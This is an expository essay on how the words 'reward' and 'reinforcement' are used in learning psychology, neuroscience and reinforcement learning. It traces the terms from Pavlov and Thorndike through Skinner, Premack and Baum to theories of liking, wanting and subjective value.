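# What "reward" and "reinforcement" mean, and proposals to separate outside events from inner value

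## How one pair of words came to name several different things

Psychologists use "reward" and "reinforcement" to explain why animals and people repeat some actions and drop others. Neuroscientists use the terms for brain activity that accompanies such learning, and AI researchers use them in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In everyday speech, a reward is something pleasant, usually something a person gets for having done something. Many behavioural scientists instead use "reward" as a synonym for "reinforcement", meaning an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The same event often fits both meanings, but the everyday meaning concerns how the recipient experiences the event, while the technical one concerns what the recipient does afterwards.

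### The lever and the pellet

Take a hungry rat in a box with a lever. The rat presses the lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats. Cells in the rat's midbrain that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fire a burst of impulses. Connections between other cells change, and over the next hour the rat presses more often. Writers have used "reward" or "reinforcement", sometimes loosely, for at least seven things in this episode:

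- the pellet, a lump of food that anyone could weigh;
- the dependence of the pellet on the press (no press, no pellet), which psychologists call a contingency;
- the procedure of delivering pellets under that rule, which the experimenter can start and stop;
- the strengthening, meaning the rise in pressing or the change in the nervous system behind it;
- the signal in the brain that drives the change in the connections;
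- the pleasure of eating, supposing the rat feels any;
- the worth that the rat has learned to expect from the lever, or from a sound that comes before food.

Some of these can be present while others are missing. An experimenter can drop the same pellets at random moments, which keeps the food but removes the contingency. A rat might eat a pellet with apparent enjoyment and never press the lever more often, because the pellet came a minute too late for the rat to connect it with the lever. And a pellet weighs the same whether the rat is starving or full, though its worth to the rat surely differs.

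Because the pellet depends on the press, this is instrumental conditioning, which many psychologists call operant conditioning: the animal learns from the consequences of its own act. The pellet is a contingent stimulus, an event whose delivery depends on what the agent does, regardless of how the agent values it. In Pavlovian, or classical, conditioning, a signal comes before the event no matter how the animal behaves, and the animal comes to respond to the signal. If a tone sounds before each pellet, whether or not the rat presses the lever, and the rat starts running to the tray at the tone, its learning is Pavlovian. *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* (2011) distinguishes the two by what the animal can predict. A Pavlovian prediction covers when food is likely to come but not how to get it, while an instrumental prediction ties the food to a particular act. Most real experiments involve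 both kinds of conditioning. The rat at the lever, for example, also hears the feeder click, which signals food.

### Food, satisfaction and drives

The word "reinforcement" apparently entered the study of animal learning through a translation. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) described a dog that had come to respond to a metronome's beat as a signal for food. The dog began to salivate nine seconds after the metronome started, and within 45 seconds it had produced eleven drops. Food placed in the mouth brought saliva in a second or two. Pavlov called this inborn response an unconditioned reflex and the acquired response to the metronome a conditioned one.

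In these lectures, to reinforce a signal is to follow it with food or anything else that sets off the inborn reflex. The dog need not earn the event or like it. Pavlov reports that a colleague injected a dog with apomorphine, a drug that causes nausea, and sounded a note as the drug took effect. After the colleague had "reinforced the tone with apomorphine" several times, the note alone made the dog restless and brought on saliva and some readiness to vomit. The injection was reinforcement in this sense, though nobody would call it a reward. Pavlov did not consider whether the dog liked the event, since new reflexes formed so reliably that there was "no need to take the subjective states of the dog into consideration".

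Sixteen years before the translation appeared, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1911) had stated the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence*. The work behind it began with cats in "puzzle boxes", which a cat could open by clawing a loop or pushing a bar. Over repeated trials, a cat's escape time might fall from 300 seconds to six or seven. In 1898 Thorndike had explained this by saying that "the resulting pleasure" stamps in the successful impulse. The 1911 law refers to satisfaction instead. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Because the satisfaction had to follow closely, Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly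 to turn a button that opened a door after one second, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by an animal's behavior rather than its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one "which the animal does nothing to avoid", and which it often acts to attain and preserve. Later theorists called his law of effect circular, arguing that satisfiers strengthen responses only because a satisfier is defined as whatever strengthens them. Thorndike's own definition seems to avoid this problem, because an observer can check what the animal seeks and keeps separately from what it later repeats. The law would be false if the states an animal seeks and keeps did not strengthen the responses that led to them.

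The definition leaves open what satisfaction is. Thorndike denied that satisfaction was the same as benefit, and gave overeating and alcoholic intoxication as potent human satisfiers. He guessed that neurons keep the synapses (the junctions between them) that favour the neurons' own life processes. In the same pages, he uses "reward" for something a trainer does, who gets an animal to learn a feat by "rewarding him when he does" it.

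Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, placed the event that reinforces behavior inside the animal's body. In his view, a need, such as lack of food, produces a drive, such as hunger, and reinforcement comes from relief. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), he held that a stimulus gains power to evoke a response when the two occur together close to "the diminution in the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". For the rat, this is a fall in the sensory signals of hunger, and the pellet strengthens pressing only because it reduces those signals. Four postulates later, however, Hull makes the strength of an incentive depend on the weight of "food given as reinforcement", where "reinforcement" means the pellet itself.

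The slide is easier to understand once one sees how much work the word had to do in the theory. Hull computed the tendency to respond as a product:

reaction potential = drive × stimulus intensity × incentive × delay factor × habit strength

Habit strength rises toward a ceiling of 1 with the number of reinforcements. Incentive rises with the weight of the food, and the delay factor falls as the food comes later. Experimenters therefore need to count, weigh and time reinforcements, which is far easier with pellets than with inner relief. Multiplying these factors by drive also separates learning from present inclination, which the word "reward" tends to merge. If the drive were zero, the product would be zero however strong the habit, so a rat could have learned to press and have no present inclination to do so.

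Hull also wavered over which inner event counted as reinforcement. *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull*, a Spanish study of Hull's 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*, traces the problem to a note in which Hull preferred a reduction in the sensory signal of the drive to a reduction in the need itself, at least until physiologists knew the mechanism. The book's formal postulate did not reflect this preference. A drug that dulled hunger without feeding the rat would be a reinforcer if only the signal had to fall, but not if the need did. B. F. Skinner, Hull's rival, avoided such choices by defining a reinforcer solely by its effect on later behaviour.

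### Electrodes and programs

A 1954 finding was hard to reconcile with drive reduction. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that a current through an electrode in a rat's brain could act as a reinforcer. Rats press bars to switch on such currents and often choose them over food and sex, as Schultz, Dayan and Montague note in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). The effect depends on where the electrode is placed. In one early survey of 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 points and avoided the current at 11. Olds concluded, against the older theory, that animals work to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort. The current provides no food, but a follower of Hull could reply that it imitates the neural effect of a falling drive. The only evidence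 for the falling drive, however, would then be the bar-pressing it was supposed to explain. Olds used "reward" and "positive reinforcement" interchangeably, and after this work it became natural to look for reward in the brain.

Meanwhile, machine designers were borrowing both words. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in which a pleasure stimulus made a machine's tentative settings permanent and a pain stimulus cancelled them. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads for the possible moves. A bead drawn at random decided the move. After each game the operator rewarded or punished the machine by adding beads to the boxes it had used or removing beads from them. Here the reward is the strengthening, since more beads of a colour make that move more likely. Later programs separate the two.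 A designer's rule, called the reward function, assigns a number, the reward, to situations or actions, and a learning rule uses that number to change the program. Researchers disagree about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, so they also disagree about whether the number arises inside or outside the agent.

One learning rule of this kind did more than any other to tie the computer scientists' vocabulary to the brain. Behavioural data on animals originally inspired the temporal-difference algorithm, and Schultz and colleagues credit Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with bringing such methods into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V, called a value function, of the total future reward that follows from each situation. At every step it computes a prediction error, δ, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of that error:

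δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

new V(current) = old V(current) + αδ

Here r is the reward signal received on the step, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 1, and that on each trial a sound comes before a pellet worth 1 and the trial then ends. The sound's value starts at 0. When the first pellet arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the sound's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, but if the pellet failed to come, the error would be 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the value would drop to 0.375.

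The pellet is worth 1 on every trial in which it comes, but the surprise shrinks. If the sound arrives without warning, the moment before it has a value of about 0, so on the third trial the onset of the sound produces an error of 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, even though r at that moment is 0. With training, the error moves from the pellet to the sound. The learner can also learn about a still earlier cue from a positive error, even with no reward signal. Pavlov describes a case consistent with this, in which an assistant showed a dog a black square and then sounded the metronome, without giving food. By the tenth pairing, the square alone drew five and a half drops of saliva.

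Schultz and colleagues compared the rule with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. A monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. This is the pattern one would expect of δ, and it would be very odd for a signal that simply registered juice. The fit is imperfect because the neurons also respond to things that are merely new, the first few times they appear, and because the model needs some record of the time since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues say almost nothing is known about the form of that record in the brain.

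The same paper uses "reward" less consistently in its prose than in its equations, where reward is the number r. It defines reward as "the positive value that a creature ascribes to an object", an act or an inner state, and adds that this value changes with the animal's condition and experience. In the next paragraph, it says it will call the unconditioned stimulus, which is the juice, "the reward". If a monkey had drunk its fill, the juice might not be a reward by the paper's definition, but it would still be what the paper calls "the reward".

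The term "reward signal" can also refer to different quantities. In *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) calls rewards "crucial objects" and then writes that dopamine neurons "emit a global reward signal". That signal is the prediction error, δ, which differs from the reward, r. When a drop of juice is fully expected, r is unchanged but the neurons don't respond to the juice. A neuroscientist may therefore use "reward signal" to mean δ, while a programmer uses it to mean r.

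Each of these usages does little harm in the laboratory where it developed, because the pellet, the pleasure and the extra pressing usually occur together there. The shared word does harm when someone learns that one of them is present and concludes from the word alone that another must be too. Macmillan's *Reward Mechanisms of the Brain*, a textbook chapter, warns students that a reward can be something liked, something wanted or a reinforcer in learning, and that these meanings are partly separable, but it uses the same word for all of them. Which of the things in the rat's box should "reward" and "reinforcement" name, and what should the others be called?

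## The view that reinforcement is only an effect on behaviour

Behaviour analysts, the school of psychologists who follow B. F. Skinner, would call the pellet a reinforcer only if the rat presses more often when pellets depend on pressing. In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner (1953) defines a reinforcer entirely by this effect, so an experimenter can identify one without guessing what the animal feels. The experimenter counts how often an animal does something, makes an event depend on its doing so, and counts again. If the count goes up, the event is a reinforcer for that animal under those conditions.

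The case for this view is strongest when people guess wrongly about what reinforces behaviour. People tend to identify reinforcers by noticing what works on themselves, but Skinner says this succeeds only when they resemble the creature in question. Suppose a teacher scolds a boy every time he shouts, and the boy shouts more. The scolding is probably a reinforcer for that boy, whatever the teacher intended, and a teacher who sees this can try giving him attention when he works instead of when he shouts. Asking the boy might not have helped, since people often can't tell which consequences keep them doing something. Meehl (1950) adds in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* that defining reinforcers by pleasure wouldn't work for unconscious motives, or for animals that cannot report pleasure.

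Behaviour analysts reserve "reinforcer" for the event, here the pellet, but "reinforcement" has two uses. Meehl uses it for the procedure of presenting the reinforcer, and many others also use it for the resulting process, the rise in pressing. The procedure can occur without the process. If a father pays his daughter for each book she reads but she reads no more than before, he has set up a contingency, but no process of reinforcement has taken place and the money was not a reinforcer for her reading.

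### Negative reinforcers, and events that only prompt

A rat that can switch off an electric shock by pressing a lever will press more often. By Skinner's test, switching off the shock reinforces pressing, and behaviour analysts call this negative reinforcement because it takes something away. Newcomers often take the phrase to mean punishment. The confusion is understandable, because Skinner also calls the shock itself a "negative reinforcer", and presenting a negative reinforcer after a press is one of the things he calls punishment. An experimenter can therefore present a reinforcer and get less of the behaviour, even though a reinforcer is supposed to be defined only by its reinforcing effect.

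The distinction between adding and removing a stimulus is also not always clear. Skinner considered the objection that the absence of the shock or bright light is the reinforcer, and replied that absence reinforces only after presence, which amounts to removal. That seems right for shocks. But if a rat in a cold box presses to turn on a heat lamp, the same change in temperature adds warmth and removes cold, and nothing in the rat's behaviour shows which description is correct.

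*A Modest Proposal for a Minor Revolution in the Language of Psychology* (1993) calls the current definitions of positive and negative reinforcement "operationally awkward and confusing" and proposes replacing them with definitions derived from Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence*. Thorndike's test was what an animal seeks or avoids, so food would be a positive reinforcer and shock a negative one. "Negative" would then presumably be associated with a decrease in behaviour, as most people expect. But the definitions would depend on what an animal seeks, whereas Skinner wanted them to depend only on what it later repeats. Other behaviour analysts keep Skinner's distinction and change only the labels, to "added" and "subtracted".

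Another objection from within the field is that the usual definitions are too broad, because an event can make behaviour more frequent without reinforcing it. Suppose an adult smiles and talks each time a baby babbles, and the baby babbles more. The smile may have reinforced the babbling, or it may simply elicit babbling, in which case it would do so whenever it came. Similarly, a food pellet that drops after a rat presses a lever may act as a cue that the feeder is on and pressing currently produces food. A careful definition would require the experimenter to rule out both possibilities. The obvious control for elicitation is to smile at the baby just as often, but at times unrelated to its babbling, and see whether the babbling rises as much. Cueing is harder to exclude, because every pellet that follows one press also comes before the next and so could cue it.

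### Does food strengthen because it is a reinforcer?

A behaviour analyst might explain why a rat presses a lever more and more by saying that pellets follow the presses and that pellets are reinforcers. This explanation is circular if the analyst's evidence that pellets are reinforcers is that the rat presses more when pellets follow. Leo Postman raised this difficulty in a 1947 review, quoted by Meehl, in which he wrote that a critic could reword Thorndike's law as "The animal does what it does because it does it".

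Every act changes something, if only the feeling in the animal's own muscles. So whenever an act becomes more frequent, some change has followed it, and a theorist could call that change the reinforcer. No experiment could then disprove the law, which is a weakness in a scientific claim.

Skinner replied that sorting events by their effects is no more circular than sorting them any other way. He conceded that it would be circular to then say that an event strengthens behaviour because it is reinforcing. His position is consistent, but it means that "reinforcer" only labels an event by its result, and most people who use the word want to explain something with it.

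Meehl tried to show that they can. He imagined a Martian scientist with no notion of reward, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after a number of runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists the results of a right turn: the rat has twisted its body to the right, is nearer a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, is in a box made of knotted wood, and has reached a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time with other rats and finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much more to a rat that has not eaten for 23 hours.

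The Martian so far knows one fact about one maze, but the same seeds also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling, marble rolling and gnawing through paper. Meehl calls a reinforcer "trans-situational" if it strengthens every response that the animal can learn. Experimenters identify those responses without referring to reinforcement. Meehl then states two laws. The Weak Law of Effect is that all reinforcers are trans-situational, and the Strong Law is that every learned increase in a response requires such a reinforcer. Either law could be false, so neither is true by definition. Someone who explains a new case of marble rolling by the seeds that followed it is also drawing on evidence from outside that case, because the maze already showed that seeds reinforce. He compares this explanation to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on it, which is shallow but informative.

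I take the logical point to be settled.

But the reply depends on reinforcers working across different tasks. Meehl said that a stimulus that strengthens one learnable response but not another would count against this. He knew of some awkward cases, such as a very hungry cat that will not learn to carry fresh liver across a room in return for food, and attributed these to a stronger response interfering. David Premack's experiments raised a more general problem.

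### Eating for the sake of running

Premack asked which activities an animal prefers when all of them are freely available, rather than which things are reinforcers. *Reward and Punishment versus Freedom* gives the resulting rule: "in any pair of responses, the more probable will reward the less probable". Premack measures probability by the time an animal spends on each activity, because an experimenter can compare minutes of eating with minutes of running, but not pellets with wheel turns.

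A hungry rat with free access to food and a running wheel spends more time eating than running. By Premack's rule, eating should therefore reinforce running, and the rat does run more when it gets a little food only after running for a set period. Less obviously, running should reinforce eating when the rat has plenty of food and water and would rather run. Premack tested this case with drinking instead of eating, because a machine can time a rat's licks. He locked the wheel and let the rats unlock it by drinking. They drank three or four times as much as before, and returned to their old level when drinking no longer unlocked the wheel. When rats are thirsty, they run in order to drink.

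Children behaved the same way. In 1958 Premack gave first-graders free access to a pinball machine and a dish that refilled with chocolates, and 61% of them spent more time playing than eating. When these children had to eat a chocolate to get a turn at the machine, they ate 26 on average, against five when both were free. Having to play to get chocolate did not make them play more. The children who preferred eating played more when they had to play to get chocolate, but did not eat more when they had to eat to play.

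The hardest result for Meehl's Weak Law comes from mildly thirsty rats, which drank most readily, ran less readily and pressed a lever least. Premack and a student, James Terhune, arranged that pressing or drinking would start a motor that turned a running wheel and forced the rat to run. The rats pressed more and drank less, so forced running reinforced one response and punished another in the same animals, even though running can strengthen drinking in other conditions. One weakness of the design is that the experimenters measured how readily the rats chose to run, but then gave them running they could not refuse, which may not be the same thing to a rat. A study of monkeys avoids this problem. The monkeys liked working a hinged door best, then a lever, then a crank. Access to the lever made them turn the crank more, but did not make them work the door more.

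Meehl accepted that the Weak Law might have exceptions and hoped that someone would find a pattern in them. Premack's rule provides one. It also deals with circularity more neatly than Meehl's reply, because an experimenter can watch the animal during free access and predict which activities will reinforce which others before trying any contingency.

The rule still needed revision. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison argued that what matters is whether the contingency holds an activity below its usual level, a condition they called response deprivation. As Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, summarises their account, an activity in this state will reinforce any other activity that is less deprived. For a simple exchange between two activities, the condition is

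required amount ÷ amount earned > usual amount of the required activity ÷ usual amount of the earned activity

Suppose that a rat with free access to both eats for 20 minutes a day and runs for five. The two accounts then give different predictions for some exchanges:

| Exchange | What the usual amount of the required activity would earn | Premack's rule | Response deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
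| Run 1 minute to eat for 1 | 5 minutes of eating (usual: 20) | Running rises | Running rises |
| Run 1 minute to eat for 10 | 50 minutes of eating (usual: 20) | Running rises | No rise |
| Eat 8 minutes to run for 1 | 2.5 minutes of running (usual: 5) | No rise in eating | Eating rises |

In the last row, running reinforces eating, even though the rat spends less time running than eating. This contradicts Premack's rule. On the revised account, it happens because the rat must eat more than usual to get its usual five minutes in the wheel.

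If either account is even roughly right, the question "Is food a reinforcer?" is incomplete. Premack says that one must also ask "With respect to what other response?", and after Timberlake and Allison one must also ask under what schedule. Reinforcing power belongs to a relation between two activities, for a particular animal under a particular schedule, and not to the food alone. Premack applies the same reasoning to the electrical stimulation that led Olds to look for reward in the brain. He reports that a thirsty enough rat will press a lever that stimulates its supposed reward centre more often when pressing also lets it drink. On his view, self-stimulation is another activity, which ranks above some activities and below others.

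This makes Skinner's definition harder to apply but does not refute it. Skinner always said that an event reinforces a given organism under given conditions. Those conditions now include what the animal would do if left alone, which is close to what an economist would call its preferences. Researchers can measure these preferences without referring to feelings, but an observer who knows only what happens outside the animal, and not what it tends to choose, cannot say which events will reinforce its behaviour.

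### Baum's case for dropping the word

William Baum, himself a behaviour analyst, thinks that the concept of reinforcement is "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He mainly objects to the idea that a reinforcer strengthens whatever response comes just before it. Skinner held this idea as well as his more cautious definition. He inferred that a reinforcer must always reinforce something, since the animal is always doing something when the reinforcer arrives. Baum replies that if a man is watching television when his pizza arrives, the pizza does not make him more inclined to watch television.

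Baum has better evidence from animals that receive food at fixed intervals regardless of what they do. John Staddon recorded that pigeons fed every 12 seconds flapped their wings and approached the chamber window early in each interval, but had stopped by the time the food came. Rats fed every 30 seconds drank and ran with the same timing. Food kept these activities going although it did not closely follow them. Avoidance is also difficult for the older theory to explain. When a rat postpones a shock by pressing a lever, no event follows the press that could strengthen it. Theorists have proposed that each press reduces an unseen fear, but Baum prefers to point to the measurable fact that rats that press more get fewer shocks.

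Baum replaces reinforcement with allocation, induction and correlation. Allocation is how an animal divides its limited time among activities, so more of one activity means less of another. Induction is the tendency of events that mattered in a species' evolution, such as food, injury or a possible mate, to bring on related activities. For example, pigeons peck when food is around, whether or not pecking produces it. Correlation requires that food be likely when a rat presses a lever and unlikely when it doesn't, not merely that food arrive after a press.

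Together these ideas are supposed to explain why a rat presses a lever for food. Because food is correlated with pressing, pressing becomes a food-related activity. Food induces food-related activities, so it induces pressing, which produces more food. Baum draws on a 1958 experiment in which Reid trained rats, pigeons and students to respond for food or tokens, then stopped delivering them. By the third day they had stopped responding. Reid then gave them a single bit of food or a token for free, and they immediately responded in a burst. The free item could have prompted these responses, but it could not have strengthened responding, which had already stopped when the item was given.

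On Baum's account, nothing would be left if experimenters ruled out cueing and eliciting, as critics of loose definitions wanted them to do to isolate true reinforcement. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (2022) describes how the account treats cues and eliciting stimuli as points on one continuum, which differ in how quickly and reliably behaviour follows.

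Some behaviour analysts welcomed the proposal, including Simonassi, Cardoso and dos Santos in *Porque a análise de Baum (2012) é importante* (2012). Others think the idea of strengthening is worth keeping. Nevin and Grace, in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000), had already proposed measuring strength by how well behaviour persists when something disrupts it. A pigeon might peck equally fast under a red light and a green one during training, yet keep pecking longer under the red light once food stops. Counting pecks during training would not reveal that difference. Killeen, who builds on Premack, also retains the idea of strength, and suggests that well-practised responses can become habits that no longer depend on the motive behind them.

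A defender of strengthening can also object that the burst in Reid's experiment shows that food can act as a prompt, but not that prompting is all it does. A free pellet would not have made an untrained rat press, so something must have lasted from the training, and "strength" was a name for it. Baum would call it the effect of a correlation. It is not obvious how much the two descriptions differ, and Baum himself says of the two general outlooks that "No experimental test can decide between them". He recommends his own as more plausible and elegant, which is a reasonable argument for preferring it but a weak one for calling the other almost certainly incorrect. The evidence does count heavily against the narrower claim that reinforcers strengthen whatever they happen to follow.

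Baum's account has some difficulty with reinforcers that have no clear bearing on survival. Meehl mentions preliminary experiments in which the click of an empty feeder reinforced the behaviour of rats that had never had the chance to connect the click with food. Supposing that novel sounds mattered to the ancestors of rats repeats the old circularity in new terms if the only evidence for it is that such sounds now induce behaviour.

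Baum (2026) makes the theory more exact in *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*. He gives an activity's power to compete for the animal's time as V = cxˢ, where x might be the rate of food, c adjusts the units and s is an exponent that experimenters estimate from data. If s were 0.5, the animal would have to get four times as much food from an activity to double that activity's power to compete. He also grants that correlated events often have to be close in time for the correlation to have any effect, which partly explains why the older theory worked as well as it did. The 2026 version still includes the rise in pressing that others call reinforcement, as an example of induction.

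Researchers still dispute whether "strengthening" explains that rise or only describes it. De Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, accept the word when it means that a response has become more probable. They object to treating strength as a hidden cause of that probability, because the only evidence for the cause is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They discuss an attempt by Killeen and Hall to treat strength as a hidden quantity behind several measures of responding, such as its rate and its persistence. In that model the overall rate of responding tracked the hidden quantity perfectly, so it is unclear what the hidden quantity adds. David Palmer defends strength as an aid to interpretation when circumstances are too complex for probabilities to be measured, and suggests that it might stand for changes in the connections between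 neurons, among other things. Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the “Strength” of Behavior*, count this against the idea because it draws attention away from behaviour and its surroundings and towards physiology, though a neuroscientist would more likely count it in the idea's favour.

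## The view that reward is something inside the agent

Suppose a hungry rat finds food at the end of a runway and runs a little faster each day. A behaviour analyst can call the food a reinforcer without explaining further. The psychologist Norman White, in a chapter of *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward*, objects that food could speed up the rat in at least three ways, only one of which involves what he would call a reward.

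The food may strengthen the link between the sight of the runway and the movements of running. The runway itself may instead become attractive, because animals approach food without training and come to approach the places and signals that go with it. Or the rat may have learned that running leads to food, and may run for the pleasant state that eating produces. White uses "reinforcement" for any process that promotes learning, so he applies it to all three, but he keeps "reward" for the pleasant state.

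A reward in White's sense must be a conscious feeling, and it affects behaviour only once the animal learns how to bring it back or prolong it. Strengthening memories, by contrast, does not require pleasure. Both pleasant and unpleasant events strengthen whatever an animal is learning at about the same time, even if the animal learns nothing about the events themselves.

To find out which process drives the rat, White borrows a test from Edward Tolman. One group of rats finds food on every run and another on half of them. Once both groups run about equally fast, the experimenter stops the food. If food merely strengthened the running, the rats that got it every time should keep going longer, because their running was strengthened twice as often. They give up sooner. White explains that a rat used to food on every run soon notices that the food has gone, while a rat used to empty runs needs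 more of them to notice. The rats therefore seem to have an expectation about what running leads to. White adds that the other two processes might still be contributing.

His argument complicates a popular test of whether a drug is pleasant. Researchers confine a rat to one compartment with the drug and another without it, on alternate days, then let it move freely between them. It usually spends more time where it had the drug. The rat never had to do anything to get the drug, so it cannot have learned an action that produces it. The compartment may now feel good, and the rat may discover during the test that walking in brings on the feeling, or the compartment may simply attract the rat. Pigeons will start to peck a lit disc if food regularly follows the light, and after such training they keep pecking more than control birds even when every peck cancels the food. This persistence is hard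 to explain by pleasure in the outcome.

Later writers also separate reward from reinforcement, though not always in the same way. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) takes a view close to White's. In this review, an emotional component makes something a reward and lets an animal pursue it according to its current needs, while reinforcement stamps in habits without emotional feedback. *Toward a common theory for learning from reward, affect, and motivation* (2013) cites White for the distinction but defines rewards as stimuli that elicit approach, whereas White treats approach as a separate process from reward.

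### Liking, wanting and learning

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson split reward into three parts. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) defines liking as the core reaction to how pleasant something is, wanting as a motivational pull called incentive salience, and learning as the associations and knowledge an animal forms about rewards. Wanting tends to dominate while an animal looks for food, and liking while it eats. Learning goes on throughout.

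In this division, reinforcement is one part of reward, whereas for White, reward is one kind of reinforcement. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* (2024) uses a similar three-part division, again with reinforcement as one part of reward. Two scientists using these different definitions could agree on every fact about a rat and still disagree about whether it had received a reward.

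Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean a reaction that an observer can measure, and leave the marks off when they mean conscious pleasure. For example, a newborn baby relaxes its face and licks its lips at a sweet taste, and makes a disgusted face at a bitter one. Rats similarly stick out their tongues rhythmically for sweet tastes and open their mouths wide in response to bitter ones. The reaction to the same taste changes with hunger and with what the animal has learned about the food, so it isn't a fixed reflex.

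They also report that "liking" can occur in people who feel no pleasure, for example when something pleasant appears too briefly for them to notice it, and can still change what they do. This contradicts White's view that a pleasant state has to be conscious to affect behaviour. White could call the unnoticed reaction something other than reward, but he would then have to accept that another inner process influences what people pursue.

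Berridge and Kringelbach argue that an effect on behaviour is not enough to define reward, because an animal might work harder for something it wants more but likes no better. The claim that this happens depends on experiments in which drugs or brain damage change wanting or liking but not both.

### Subjective value

Schultz, who records from single neurons, is closer to the behaviour analysts. He thinks that behaviour has to define rewards, because no sense organ detects reward as the eye detects light. A chemical analysis of juice would not show whether a monkey would cross its cage to drink it. Schultz accepts that anything an animal comes back for is a reward. But rewards do more than strengthen behaviour. They also attract animals, guide choices and produce emotions, and juice is still a reward when the monkey is too busy to press a lever for it. By Skinner's test, juice that strengthened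 no behaviour under those conditions would not be a reinforcer under them.

Schultz divides a reward into its sensory features, its power to grab attention and its value, and says that only the value makes it a reward. He describes this subjective value as the brain's assessment of how useful the thing is for survival and reproduction. Scientists cannot observe this value, so they must infer it from what the animal approaches and chooses. Choice can conflict with usefulness, though, as when a monkey chooses a sweetener with no calories over something nourishing. Schultz could say that the monkey's brain has misjudged how useful the sweetener is, but the experimenter would still have to record the sweetener's subjective value as high.

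The idea is much older than neuroscience. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe a puzzle that Daniel Bernoulli took up in 1738. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays you $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Your average winnings are

½ × $1 + ¼ × $2 + ⅛ × $4 + … = 50¢ + 50¢ + 50¢ + …

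which is infinite, and yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli's answer was that each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. If the worth of a prize grows as its logarithm, and we ignore whatever money the player already has, the whole game is worth exactly as much as $2 in the hand.

Animals can't name a price, but they can choose. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers a monkey one drop of juice A or several drops of juice B, and then repeats the test after the monkey has drunk a lot of A. The invented results might be:

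| Drops of B offered against one drop of A | Chooses B at first | Chooses B after drinking A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 18% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 81% |
| 4 | 83% | 96% |

At first the monkey chooses one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, which suggests it is indifferent between them. If three drops of B are worth three times as much as one, then a drop of A is worth three times as much as a drop of B. After the monkey has had its fill of A, the ratio falls to 2 to 1. The juices' chemistry has not changed, so the change in the ratio must have something to do with the monkey. *The case for economics when dealing with biological reinforcement*, a page on Schultz's website, makes the same point about momentary needs, and adds that computers running reinforcement models do not distinguish a reward's physical size from its subjective value.

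A change in the ratio could mean that A has become worse or that B has become better, though comparing both with water would help show which. The ratio also can't show that one monkey cares more about juice than another, because both might trade at 3 to 1 even if one is desperate for either juice and the other is barely interested. Schultz accepts this limit and calls subjective values incomparable between individuals.

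The ratio measures what Daniel Kahneman and others call decision utility, the weight that an outcome carries when someone chooses, rather than experienced utility, which is how good the outcome feels when it comes. Suppose a man picks crisps over an orange every evening, but whenever he does eat an orange, he says he enjoys it more than crisps. For him, crisps have the higher decision utility and oranges have the higher experienced utility. White's "reward" is close to experienced utility, whereas Schultz's subjective value is a kind of decision utility. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that a value inferred from preferences captures "wanting" but not "liking".

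### Whether the inner quantity explains anything

Behaviour analysts can object to subjective value in the same way that de Haan and Simon object to "strength". It is circular to say that the monkey chooses juice A because A has a higher subjective value, if the only evidence for that value is the choice.

Definitions of feeling can have the same fault. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, and positive affect as what rewards or the absence of punishers produce. These definitions are a reasonable way to decide what to measure, but they make it true by definition that whatever an animal works for produces positive affect. Anyone who adopts them therefore cannot discover that animals work for food because it produces positive affect.

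Schultz has a good answer, which resembles Meehl's defence of reinforcers. Values that an experimenter infers from some choices can predict others. If one drop of A is worth three of B, and one drop of B is worth two of water, the monkey should be indifferent between one drop of A and six of water. If it were indifferent at four instead, no fixed set of values would fit its choices, and the experimenter would have learned something the first two measurements did not imply.

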